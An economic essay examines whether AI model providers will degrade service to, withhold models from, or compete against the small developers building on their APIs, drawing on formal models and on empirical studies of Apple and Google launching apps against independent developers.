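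Here pρη is 0.049 and the last term, the profit from lost customers, is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. The solution is q_i = 0.50. At that point a further improvement would bring in fees at a rate of 0.098, lose customers worth 0.018 and cost 0.08, so the provider gains nothing by going further. Subtracting one result from the other gives Besanson's formula for the gap:

q_U − q_i = (1/γ){αm_U s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q_i}

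The gap in the example is 0.29. It widens if the provider's margin on its own product rises, and narrows if rivals pay more for access or react more strongly to poor service. If rivals left three times as readily, so that η is 1.5 and pρη is 0.147, the provider would no longer have a reason to discriminate against them. It would choose a q_i of about 0.90, which is better than the service it gives itself. In practice it would probably give both the same service, and Besanson's full model includes an extra cost that discourages a provider from serving rivals better than itself.

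Falling model prices therefore have two opposite effects. A provider that earns less from each rival loses less by driving it away, but the competition that pushes prices down also gives rivals more providers to switch to. If the fee in the example halves while rivals leave three times as readily, pρη is 0.0735 and rivals get about 0.62, which is more than the original 0.50 but still well below 0.79.

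Most of the gap in the example comes from the provider giving its own product a better service than it would have sold to anyone. Competing with developers lowers the service they get by only 0.05, from the roughly 0.55 they would get if the provider had no product of its own. Rivals may lose customers to the provider's better product, but many people would call this ordinary competition.

Even a small drop in quality can have further effects, however. In the model, a rival with fewer customers earns less from improving its product, so it does less to improve it and loses more customers. If that work would have included hiring a programmer or someone to answer the phone, poor service from the provider means fewer jobs even when the rival survives.

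The market shares in the example are fixed, although in Besanson's full model they change with quality. The model also has only one provider. Rivals that close, move to another supplier or split their requests between suppliers all count towards η, so the model can't show whether providers would compete to treat developers better or all treat them equally badly. Rivals pay a flat fee in the model, whereas real developers pay for each token. When a customer leaves a real lease checker for the provider's version, the provider loses that customer's API revenue, so it gains less from poaching than the model implies.

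Besanson also estimates the gap for real companies, getting 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. Anthropic's figure is small because Besanson attributes about 80% of its revenue to businesses and the API, and the company would be foolish to risk that revenue. But many of the inputs are guesses, as Besanson acknowledges, and the results don't follow from them. With the values listed for Google, the formula can't give a gap above about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. Nobody had systematically measured the real gaps by April 2026. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a provider's own product and its API for several months and comparing the results, though it would be hard to rule out differences that aren't deliberate.

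A provider may also treat developers well at first and worse later. In another version of the model, developers build their products around one provider's AI model, so switching to another costs money. Suppose a developer could earn $100,000 a year with another provider but would have to spend $30,000 to switch. Its current provider can let the service get worse until the developer earns only $70,000 that year without giving it a reason to leave. A founder who expects this may never start the business.

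### Keeping the best model back

Providers can also use their newest models before anyone else. Sarah Wang, Casado's colleague at a16z, told Latent Space that model companies now put each breakthrough into their own applications, gain users and use that growth to raise more money. They could also choose not to sell their best model at all.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that whether a company should sell access to its best model or keep it for its own products depends on how far ahead the company is. With a long lead, it can charge a high price for access. If several companies are level, access is cheap and the profit is in products. With a narrow lead, which Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic had in July 2026, a company may do best to use its top model only in its own products, so that rivals have to use older models. Nathan Lambert,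 an AI researcher cited by Narayanan and Kapur, predicts that the leading providers will let their API businesses decay to protect their more profitable products.

Besanson describes this kind of restriction with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is how far the generally available model falls short of the best one. If the best model scores 100 on some test and the generally available one scores 70, τ is 0.3. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the best model. Besanson argues that the provider's advantage over its rivals grows as either number rises, as long as the other isn't zero. A developer can partly work around slow responses, but it can't work around being unable to buy the best model.

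However, Besanson's argument that excluding more customers pays includes the customers who move to the provider's product but leaves out the API sales the provider gives up. Those sales could be very large. According to Big Technology, withholding the best models would probably demolish API revenue. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Any advantage from withholding a model would also last only until another company sold one that was just as good.

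A provider may also have good reasons to limit access to a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Besanson accepts that such a restriction can benefit society even if it also favours the provider.

How much a developer would lose by not having the newest model depends on its customers. In an article about Cursor, a16z says that users of some business software don't care which model it runs on as long as the results are good, but that programmers care a great deal. Property managers probably wouldn't notice if the lease checker ran on last year's model, but a coding tool without the newest one could lose its users within weeks.

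## The case that independent businesses can keep their place

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, spent years sending its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026 it launched its own model, Tenet, which is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product. OpenAI is one of Harvey's investors (The Next Web, *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, 2026). Harvey made Tenet by further training Kimi K3 on legal work. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

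Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's co-founder, thinks other companies will eventually do something similar. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, he argues that application companies can compete with richer AI labs by using what the whole industry produces instead of building everything themselves. He and Sequoia, a Harvey investor, profit if he is right. Marco Taboga, a Bank of Italy economist with no such stake, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them, and that companies with customers' trust, private data and good distribution are the most likely to keep their profits. Those advantages could protect Harvey, but Taboga applies his argument mainly to the large American providers.

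### Switching to another model

A developer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the maker later changes the terms for newer versions. Most small developers would rent the model from a hosting company instead. Since any host can offer the same model, competition should keep the price close to the cost of renting the chips, as Taboga notes about DeepSeek R1.

Kimi K3's list price at release was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Serving the lease checker's heavy user would cost $5.40 a month on K3, compared with $14.40 on Claude Fable 5.2. But K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the median model in one set of tests, and if it did the same with leases, the bill would be $7.20. It also ran at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5, which would matter more to a programmer than to a property manager.

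American companies already use such models heavily. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen regard the trend as a security risk and had no reason to make it sound attractive, but they found that businesses were choosing Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified the underlying model.

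DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told the investigators that it could stop using most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months. A solo founder has less to switch over than DoorDash, but no one to assign to a six-month replacement.

Many smaller developers mix open and closed models too. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half of developers used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also reports that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often. Developers complained more about open models' running costs, security and maintenance than about poor performance.

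The uses of open models have been changing. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, found that more than half of open-model use was roleplay and storytelling, while work tied to revenue stayed with closed models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to mix models. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

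Open models still trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The actual gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

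How well an open model can substitute also depends on the kind of work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which means experts would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. Lease review is this kind of work, so a lease checker that falls back on an open model would save money but do a somewhat worse job.

Government restrictions could also take the fallback away. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Start-ups selling to those customers would have to use American open models, which are currently about six months behind. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, though few small businesses would be large enough to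 be affected.

Leaving a provider has costs even when a good alternative exists. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and a developer loses this discount when it moves. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested this by sending the same conversation history to a DeepSeek model that had it stored and a Qwen model that did not. The premium for moving grew with the length of the history. It came entirely from the lost discount, since Qwen's full price was about 45% below DeepSeek's. The premium therefore matters more for a coding agent that has been working for hours than for the lease checker, which starts afresh with each lease.

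Experience with a particular model may be harder to move. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer learns to adapt one provider's model before a rival provider arrives in the second period. If the developer's experience would save it little work in the second period, the first provider charges a high fee, shares everything that helps developers adapt its model, and lets the developer leave. If the experience would save more work, the provider keeps the high fee but shares less, because some of what it shares would also make the rival's model easier to adapt. If the experience would save a great deal of work, the provider cuts its fee and shares more again, so that the developer invests heavily and stays by choice. A developer can therefore be hard to move and still get good terms at first, though the provider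 charges the high fee in the second period.

Large companies mostly stay with their model provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same provider. Yet OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models nearly halved between 2023 and 2025. A provider can lose share while keeping its customers because companies usually add a new provider without dropping the old one.

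### The provider's own revenue

A provider that cuts off a developer also loses a customer. Suppose running the model costs the lease checker's provider half of the $14.40 it charges for the heavy user, which leaves $7.20 a month. If the provider sold its own lease checker for the same $20, it would keep $12.80. If it cut off the start-up, it would lose $7.20 on every customer and gain $12.80 on each one who switched to its product, so it would profit only if more than 56% of them switched. If the start-up can connect to another model within a week, most customers will never have a reason to switch.

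If the provider copies the product without cutting off access, it keeps its fees from everyone who stays with the start-up. It gains $5.60 a month on each customer it wins, which is the $12.80 it earns by selling directly minus the $7.20 it earned through the start-up. So API revenue won't stop the provider from copying, but it makes small markets less attractive. If launching a lease checker costs $500,000, the provider must win about 7,400 of the start-up's customers to recover that in a year. It would need only about 3,300 if it earned nothing from the start-up.

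As in Besanson's model, this protection weakens as AI models get cheaper. If competition pushes the provider's fee for the heavy user down to $8, the provider earns only 80 cents, and cutting off the start-up is profitable if more than about 6% of customers move to the provider's product.

Developers also differ in bargaining power. A threat to leave from Cursor or GitHub Copilot would have been serious for Anthropic in 2025, given how much of its revenue came from them. Losing the lease checker would have no noticeable effect on Anthropic. Small developers benefit when a provider sets the same prices and terms for everyone, since it can't then impose worse ones on them without doing the same to its largest customers. But a provider can still single out a customer, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

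### What a copy would still lack

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece tried to explain why inventors so often lose to imitators. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use the machines, and EMI wasn't set up to provide it. Within six years of launching the scanner in the United States, EMI had lost its lead to better-equipped competitors, and two years later it had left the business.

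Teece called things like service, manufacturing and distribution complementary assets, because an invention needs them to make money. Some, such as office space, are generic and anyone can buy them, while others are specialised to the product and hard to acquire. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever holds the specialised assets, so an imitator without them may earn little even from a perfect copy.

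Investors seemed to reason this way when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga found that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell by 35% and 17% over the next two days. Alibaba and Tencent, which also make models but have large businesses around them, fell by about 1%. Other news was moving markets that week, so the figures are only suggestive. Complementary assets also favour giants, since Google and Microsoft hold far more of them than almost any start-up.

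Most of what the lease checker uses is generic. Anyone can rent the same model, a server and a payment system, and rivals can collect sample leases. Its specialised assets would be things it built up over time, such as a record of which clauses later led to disputes, or a connection to the software its customers use for rent and repairs. It could also accept liability, so that it or its insurer would pay if it missed a ruinous clause. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would probably hesitate to promise that. A lease checker that merely displays the model's answer has none of these advantages, so Teece's argument gives no reason to expect it to keep its place.

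A local heating repair firm is in a much better position. Suppose it has an owner and two engineers, and uses AI to answer calls and write quotes. It has insurance, a gas licence, a van that can arrive within the hour, and records of the boiler in every house it has visited. A provider could copy its call-handling software in an afternoon, but that wouldn't enable it to repair boilers. Other heating firms in town have vans and licences too, so these assets protect the firm from the provider but not from local competitors. If people start asking an AI assistant to find them an engineer, the provider controls introductions to customers, which are scarce, and may charge for them.

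Many people who start businesses because AI made it cheap have few specialised assets. AI makes software much cheaper to write but doesn't shorten the time it takes to earn a gas licence, so the best-protected businesses are often the ones that AI does least to help people start. Some solo founders already have specialised assets. Dana Snyder, who built software for small charities, already had a consultancy that served them. A lawyer who leaves a firm to work alone keeps her licence and reputation, though usually not the client files.

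Harvey's history supports Teece. Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* reports that by mid-2025 general models had overtaken an earlier Harvey custom model on the company's own legal test. Harvey then put more effort into fitting its software to how law firms work, with former lawyers on staff to help customers use it. Tenet, which Harvey calls a research preview, could be overtaken in the same way. Harvey also plans to train models for individual law firms, and those may keep their advantage longer, but Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) describes a substantial project for each firm and each kind of work. Harvey, valued at $15.5 billion, can afford that, while a solo founder might manage it for one or two customers.

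### When a provider's product brings customers

Canva, which makes design software, treats AI assistants as a way to reach customers. People can create Canva designs from inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and Canva says this is "bringing millions of users to Canva". It says use of its app in Claude quadrupled in March 2026. Anthropic released its own design product the following month, but built it with Canva's technology.

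Canva made these claims in a press release about its partnership with Anthropic, and they don't show how many of the users were new or paying. Canva already had 265 million monthly users, so even five million new ones would add less than 2%. The Next Web points out that if assistants learn to produce finished designs themselves, people may stop needing Canva.

Canva is also preparing to operate without the providers. Its co-founder Cliff Obrecht told Gordon that with so many users "we have to own our models" (*Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, 2026). Asplund thinks Canva's wide range of marketing tools protects it, and that single-product companies such as the slide-maker Gamma are more exposed (*Canva at $4B ARR growing 43% YoY*, 2026). Investors have been more pessimistic about design software generally. By April 2026, shares in Canva's competitor Figma had lost almost 85% of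 their value since it went public, even though its revenue grew 41% in 2025.

Economic theory gives another reason why a supplier's entry can help the business it competes with. *The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment* (Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington, 2007) models a supplier that begins selling directly to its retailer's customers. In the lease checker's case, the provider sets an access fee per customer, the start-up decides how many customers to serve, and the provider then decides how many to serve itself. Suppose each customer pays $100 minus the total number of customers served, and the only cost besides the access fee is what the provider spends on selling to each customer directly.

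| | No direct sales | Direct selling costs $54 | Direct selling costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access fee | $50 | $41 | $45 |
| Start-up's customers | 25 | 36 | 20 |
| Provider's own customers | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Price customers pay | $75 | $59 | $55 |
| Start-up's profit | $625 | $648 | $200 |
| Provider's profit | $1,250 | $1,501 | $1,525 |

The access fee falls because the start-up becomes more sensitive to it. Each customer the start-up gains now also discourages the provider from selling directly, so cutting the fee brings in twice as much extra business as before. When direct selling costs $54, the provider does better leaving most sales to the start-up, and everyone gains, including customers. When it costs $30, the provider takes more than half the market and the start-up loses two-thirds of its profit.

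The start-up gains only if direct selling costs the provider more than about $53. That threshold applies only if the start-up commits to a number of customers first, which API customers don't do. If both companies choose at the same time, the threshold rises to $62.50. So the provider's entry helps the start-up only when the provider is bad at selling to property managers or, in other words, when the start-up holds the complementary assets.

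In other theories, entry benefits customers at the independent firm's expense. *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) models a marketplace whose owner competes with an innovative seller. The owner's product limits what that seller can charge. Forcing the owner to choose between running the marketplace and selling on it often helps sellers but leaves consumers worse off. But consumers can also lose out if the owner copies the seller's product, because the seller then has less reason to innovate.

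A provider can also enter a market by buying a developer. In the model by Xu and colleagues, the developer no longer pays a fee after the merger, so it keeps more of what each customer brings in and puts more work into the product. Its effort in the first period is:

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c

Here η is how much the provider shares to help developers adapt its model, θ is revenue per unit of use, w is the fee and c is the cost of effort. With the paper's illustrative values of η = 1.5, θ = 5, w = 2.5 and c = 1, effort is about 3.1. The merger removes the fee, which doubles effort to 6.25.

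The drawback is that the merged company has to keep using its own model even if a rival's would be easier to adapt. Customers gain from the merger if experience with the provider's model is valuable enough, and can lose if it isn't. The economic model includes only one developer, so it can't show what happens to other developers when their supplier buys a competitor.

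## What happened when Apple and Google launched apps of their own

In theory, a platform owner's entry can help or hurt independent firms, so only real launches can show whether it drives them out. Apple and Google have launched many phone apps and features of their own while running stores for other developers' apps. Both stores publish every app's price, ratings and updates, so researchers can follow thousands of developers month by month.

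*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) studies 22 occasions between September 2016 and April 2021 when Apple moved into a market that independent developers already served. In ten cases, Apple released a separate app that people could choose to install, such as Translate or Measure. In the other twelve, it built features into the iPhone's operating system, such as additions to Camera, Notes and Health.

### Fewer new apps, but no more closures

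The App Store's own categories are too broad to show who competes with whom. Productivity, for example, includes both password managers and shift planners. Leyden instead used a language model to turn each app's description into a list of 384 numbers, so that apps with similar purposes get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96. Identical lists score 1.

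Leyden's study defines a market as every app that scores at least 0.6 for similarity to Apple's product. The typical app scored about 0.64 and none reached 0.90, so Apple was offering an alternative to these apps, whereas Amazon sometimes sells the same item as one of its sellers. Built-in features have no store description, so Leyden had Anthropic's Claude write one for each from Apple's release notes.

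Leyden's control group for his difference-in-differences comparison was Google Play apps in the same market. This works only if Google wasn't launching a similar product at the same time as Apple. Google had already offered one for years in nine of the markets, launched one much later in eight and never launched one in four. The exception was augmented reality, where Google's developer tools arrived five months after Apple's.

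After Apple's launches, the number of new independent apps fell by about 22% relative to Google Play. The typical market had been gaining three or four new apps a month in each store, so the fall is about one app a month. Leyden counted only apps that reached a top-200 list on at least one day, so some of the fall could come from developers who still launched an app but never made a list, which would also be bad for founders.

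The number of new apps fell clearly in 14 of the 22 markets and rose clearly in two. Excluding the three months before each launch, when many developers already knew what was coming, hardly changes the estimate. The effect disappears when the similarity cut-off rises to 0.7, but few apps are left at that level. A more serious concern is that Apple's launches were spread over five years, so the standard calculation can compare later markets with ones Apple had already entered. Two methods that avoid this give a fall of about 14%, which is too imprecise to rule out chance.

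Closures did not change on average. More apps closed than expected in six markets, fewer closed in seven and nine showed no clear difference.

It makes sense that entry by Apple or Google would deter newcomers without closing existing apps. A founder deciding whether to build an app needs to recover the cost of building it, while a developer who already has one only needs to cover the cost of keeping it in the store, and may stay even for a fifth of the old profit. An app can also sit in the store for years after its owner has taken another job. The absence of extra closures shows that apps stayed on sale, but not that they still earned their developers a living.

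### Did independent apps start charging?

Leyden found that the average price of apps already in the market rose by 42 cents, from a base of 75 cents, after Apple launched its free products. Free competitors would normally push prices down. The share of existing apps that were free fell by 5.8 percentage points, while apps that already charged barely raised their prices.

One explanation is that Apple takes the users who would never have paid. Suppose a free translation app has 100,000 users and earns 20 cents a year from adverts for each one, or $20,000 in total. If the developer charged for the app, 3,000 people a year would buy it and the developer would keep $4 from each sale, or $12,000, so the app stays free. Then Apple's translator takes 60,000 of the users who wouldn't pay. Adverts now bring in only $8,000, while charging would still bring in $12,000, so the developer starts charging.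 The higher price is a sign of harm here, because the developer earns $8,000 a year less than before.

Another explanation is that developers keep an app free to build an audience they can earn money from later. Once Apple is likely to attract the new users, the developer gains less by waiting and may as well charge existing users.

The change was much larger for built-in features. They raised average prices by 59 cents and cut the share of free apps by 7.6 percentage points, while separate apps raised prices by 5 cents and barely reduced the share of free apps. Leyden thinks this is because nobody can avoid a built-in feature. People have to find a separate app such as Apple's Translate, compare it with others and install it, but a built-in feature arrives with an operating system update. Every independent app then has to be better than something its customers already have.

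That is a good reason to expect a difference, but the price data may not show one. The appendix to *Sherlocking* gives the share of free apps in each market for the nine months before and after Apple's launch. The table below converts those figures into the share of apps that charged, with both stores combined.

| Market | Apple's launch | Apps that charged, before | Apps that charged, after |
|---|---|---|---|
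| Five markets, including clocks and home controls | September 2016 | 0% | 0% |
| Camera | September 2017 | 0% | 61% |
| Developer tools | September 2017 | 0% | 69% |
| Notes | September 2017 | 0% | 59% |
| Radio | October 2017 | 4% | 48% |
| Animoji (animated faces) | November 2017 | 11% | 55% |
| Health, second launch | March 2018 | 9% | 14% |
| Walkie-talkie | September 2018 | 31% | 31% |
| Apple Music | September 2019 | 36% | 36% |

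No app in the first eight markets has a price before September 2017. The simplest explanation is that the data contain no prices before that month, so every app looks free. It is hard to believe that hundreds of camera, developer and note-taking apps were all free until the month Apple arrived. The later rows fit this explanation. Only two of the nine months before the Animoji launch fall in or after September 2017. If 55% of those apps charged all along, the data would show 55% for two months and zero for seven, an average of 12%, which is close to the actual 11%. The same calculation gives 5% for radio and 9% for health, against actual figures of 4% and 9%.

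If this is right, the records make apps in both stores appear to start charging at about the time of Apple's launches. If App Store apps were more likely to charge than Google Play apps, the App Store would show the bigger jump, so comparing the stores wouldn't remove the error. The study's largest price effects are in notes, developer tools, cameras and radio, all of which Apple entered with built-in features in September or October 2017. The error could therefore largely explain both the move to paid apps and the gap between built-in features and separate apps. Even without it, neither the rise in prices nor the fall in free apps is statistically significant once Leyden allows for apps in the same market moving together. The error doesn't affect the fall in new apps, which isn't measured from prices.

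### Apps most like Apple's

Independent apps also gained a little from Apple's arrival. Their average rating rose by 0.03 stars, and their total number of ratings grew about 1.7 percentage points faster each month. Leyden treats new ratings as a rough measure of demand, since the stores don't publish downloads.

He then estimated how these gains varied with similarity to Apple's product. Apps that were somewhat similar, with scores below about 0.75, gained. Above that score the gains shrank, and they turned into losses for the most similar apps. If Apple's launches raise interest in a whole category, as AppleInsider suggested, an app that offers more than Apple's can win some of the new users, while one that does exactly the same thing has nothing extra to attract them and loses some of its existing users.

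The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 522 of the 3,312 apps scored 0.7 or more, so the results for the closest apps depend on a small part of the sample. The overall gain in demand is also uncertain, because one of the alternative methods gives a fifth of the original figure, which could be chance. When Leyden splits the launches into built-in features and separate apps, the gain is close to zero for both, which is odd because the overall average should lie between the two.

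### Google Photos, and the fear of Google

Google released its Photos app in May 2015 without announcing it beforehand, and it had 100 million monthly users within five months. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) used a random sample of Google Play apps to compare photography apps with apps in other categories in the three months before and after the launch. It used developers' update notes to identify major updates, which add features or content. In the 2018 journal version, which covered 6,620 apps, photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps that the launch did not affect.

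The researchers attributed the effect to extra attention from users rather than to developers racing to keep up with Google. In their explanation, the launch brought photography apps more users, whose comments gave developers ideas and a reason to act on them. The effect was strongest for larger developers and those with apps in several categories, so someone working alone on one photo app probably gained less.

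Zhu and Wen found nearly the opposite for Android developers who expected Google to enter. Zhu and Wen took Apple's earlier launch of a similar product on the iPhone as a sign that Google might follow. The affected developers shifted their effort from the threatened apps to new and safer ones and raised the threatened apps' prices.

The threat of entry can make improving an app a poor investment, just as it can make hiring staff a poor investment, and charging more brings in money while the app still has customers. The threat may also explain why the two studies disagree. Google had rarely entered its developers' markets before launching Photos and gave no warning, so those developers had no chance to cut back beforehand.

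However, *Effects of Platforms' Entry into Own Marketplace* (Jamison, Tecza and Wang, 2023) reports that Zhu and Wen also found less innovation after Google actually entered. Jamison and colleagues suspect that this finding depends on which apps were studied. Zhu and Wen looked at apps for flashlights, podcasts and limiting what some users of a device can do. Developers can add little to a flashlight app, whereas a photo app that Google has outdone at sorting pictures can still improve its filters.

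Zhu and Wen's findings also create a problem for Leyden's. If Android developers react when Apple enters a market, Google Play apps are not an unaffected comparison group. For example, if Apple's launch cut new apps by 30% in the App Store and by 10% on Google Play, where developers fear that Google will be next, the comparison would show a fall of only about 22%, since 70 is 22% less than 90. The comparison could also overstate the damage if some developers responded to Apple by launching their apps on Google Play instead. Leyden repeated his analysis of existing apps using only those sold in one store and got similar results, but that doesn't test the estimate for new apps.

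### Developers who had another store to go to

Apple announced Files, an app for managing documents on the phone and in cloud storage, in June 2017 and built it into the iPhone's software that September. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) compared the 100 App Store utilities most similar to Files with utilities that did something else, from December 2016 to January 2018.

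Developers who sold only through the App Store updated their file apps 126% more often, from only about one update a year for each app to about two. Developers who also sold on Google Play were 14% less likely to keep their affected apps in the App Store, and about 10% less likely to keep their other apps there. On Google Play, their updates rose by 83% and their new releases by 360%, from about three releases a quarter for every 100 developers to about 13.

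Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi's explanation is that moving between the two stores is hard. Apps for each usually need different programming languages, and iPhone apps need an Apple computer to build them. A developer who already works on both can shift effort in a week, while one who knows only the iPhone may find it easier to stay and compete. They also interviewed some developers who sold in both stores. One said "I can't compete with Apple" and that he had stopped investing in his file manager after Files came out.

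Multi-homing saved these businesses but not their products. Most of the developers' extra work on Google Play went into apps unrelated to files, and they updated their Android file apps less often than before. The lease checker's owner would use a second provider for a different purpose, to keep the same product running. That wouldn't win back customers who left for a lease checker launched by the first provider.

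Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi also looked at Microsoft's launch of a to-do list app and SanDisk's launch of a cloud storage app in the App Store. Developers didn't noticeably respond to either. When Apple launched its own apps, developers seem to have been reacting to its control of the iPhone and the App Store, not just to a rich competitor.

Leyden's study of 22 launches does not include Files, but the two sets of results are compatible. When Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi pool all the affected developers, the fall in the number who kept their apps going is small enough that it could be due to chance. That average combines one group that was leaving with another that stayed.

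### More downloads beside Apple's apps, fewer beside Google's

In *Choosing Product Space*, Jamison and Yu (2026) asked whether independent apps get more or fewer downloads when the platform owner has an app in the same market. They used monthly estimates through May 2021 from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for 15,743 App Store apps and 29,546 Google Play apps. Like Leyden, they grouped apps by their descriptions, which gave just over 100 markets in each store.

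Independent apps had more downloads where Apple had an app and fewer where Google did. Jamison and Yu suggest this reflects how the companies make money. Apple mostly sells devices, and good apps of any kind make an iPhone more attractive. Google gets nearly 80% of its revenue from advertising, so it benefits from drawing people's attention to its own apps. Google's apps were also more often among the leaders in their markets (29 of its 42 apps in the data, compared with four of Apple's ten).

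The finding about Google depends on a statistical correction. In a simple comparison, independent apps had more downloads in markets where Google had an app. But Google may choose markets that are already growing, which would make its presence look helpful. Jamison and Yu therefore used earlier information about competing apps, such as their ratings and revenue, to predict where Google would have an app, then measured how downloads changed with the predicted presence. The effect became negative. The method assumes that competitors' past revenue affects an app's downloads only by influencing where Google enters and how often developers update, which would be false if high revenue also reflects lasting demand for that kind of app. The finding about Apple is positive with or without the correction, but it is based on only ten apps, which can cover at most ten of the 108 App Store markets.

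An earlier study by Jamison and colleagues found something similar using whole store categories. Apple's launches were associated with more downloads, updates and new apps from independent developers, while Google's made no difference to downloads and may have slightly reduced the number of users. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank where Jamison is a non-resident fellow, published the earlier study. Both studies used Sensor Tower data and received funding from the Digital Markets Initiative at the University of Florida, where Jamison works.

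### Fitting the findings together

The studies disagree most about new apps. Leyden found fewer after Apple's launches, while Jamison and colleagues found more. Much of the difference can come from how broadly each study defines the market. Suppose a category gains 1,000 new apps a month, of which 20 are sleep trackers. If Apple launches a sleep tracker, new sleep trackers might fall to 16 a month while other new apps in the category rise from 980 to 1,000. A study of sleep trackers would correctly report a 20% fall, and a study of the whole category would correctly report a rise of nearly 2%. Zhu and Wen's finding that developers move to safer products suggests that some developers who would have made sleep trackers made other apps instead.

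The offset claim depends more on the total number of founders than on the number in any one market. A founder who builds a recipe app because Apple has entered sleep tracking still counts toward that total. But she has probably given up her best idea for her second best, so her business may earn less and she may have less reason to hire.

Entry by Apple or Google can also raise downloads of existing apps while reducing the number of new ones. If Apple's launch makes sleep tracking popular, established apps with thousands of good reviews may gain users, but a developer who has not started yet faces a free Apple product and stronger rivals, and stays away. A study that measures only downloads would miss the loss of new apps.

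The studies are harder to reconcile on whether being similar to Apple's product helps an app. Jamison and Yu found that apps closer to Apple's had more downloads, while Leyden found that the closest ones lost out. How Jamison and Yu measured closeness may explain part of the difference. In at least one version of their test, an app's closeness is zero if Apple has no app in its market, so a positive result could mean only that apps do better in markets Apple has entered, however similar they are to Apple's product. Jamison and Yu also found that apps similar to the most popular ones in their market got fewer downloads, which fits Leyden's result if Apple's product is one of the popular ones.

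Leyden's study deserves the most weight on the question of new apps because it covers the most launches in narrow markets. The studies of a single launch are better at showing how developers respond, but Google Photos and Apple Files could each be unusual. Effects differ so much between Apple's 22 markets that it would be easy to pick one launch that helped developers and another that hurt them.

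### Who is missing from the data

Several of the encouraging results describe only apps that survived. Leyden's analysis of prices and ratings, for example, includes only apps that stayed in the store for nine months after the launch. Suppose ten apps each earn $100 a month. After Apple enters, four close and the other six each earn $110. A study of the survivors would find a 10% gain, even though the group as a whole lost 34% of its income.

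The apps also had to spend at least 10% of their days on a top-200 list, counting days after Apple's launch, so an app that Apple knocked off the lists might not qualify. Of the App Store apps that were ever on a list, 80% fell short of 10%, compared with 68% on Google Play. Leyden says this is consistent with some apps losing ground after Apple arrived. His results for prices and ratings were similar when he chose apps using only their rankings before the launch, so this problem seems small, but that check still leaves out the apps that closed.

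Jamison and Yu dropped apps with incomplete records or descriptions in other languages, and say that this excluded apps on the fringe of the market, where many one-person businesses would be. Foerderer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by sampling at random from all of Google Play, but they followed apps for only three months after a launch, which is too short to see most closures.

People who gave up before releasing anything appear in the studies only as part of the fall in new apps, and employees don't appear at all. The stores list products, and a listing could belong to a student or to a company with 40 staff. One developer told Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi that most mobile app firms are small teams. If so, even a large change in the number of apps would directly affect few jobs.

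## What happened when Amazon sold against its own sellers

Apple and Google competed with developers by making different apps that did similar jobs, while Amazon can sell the same item that one of its independent sellers offers.

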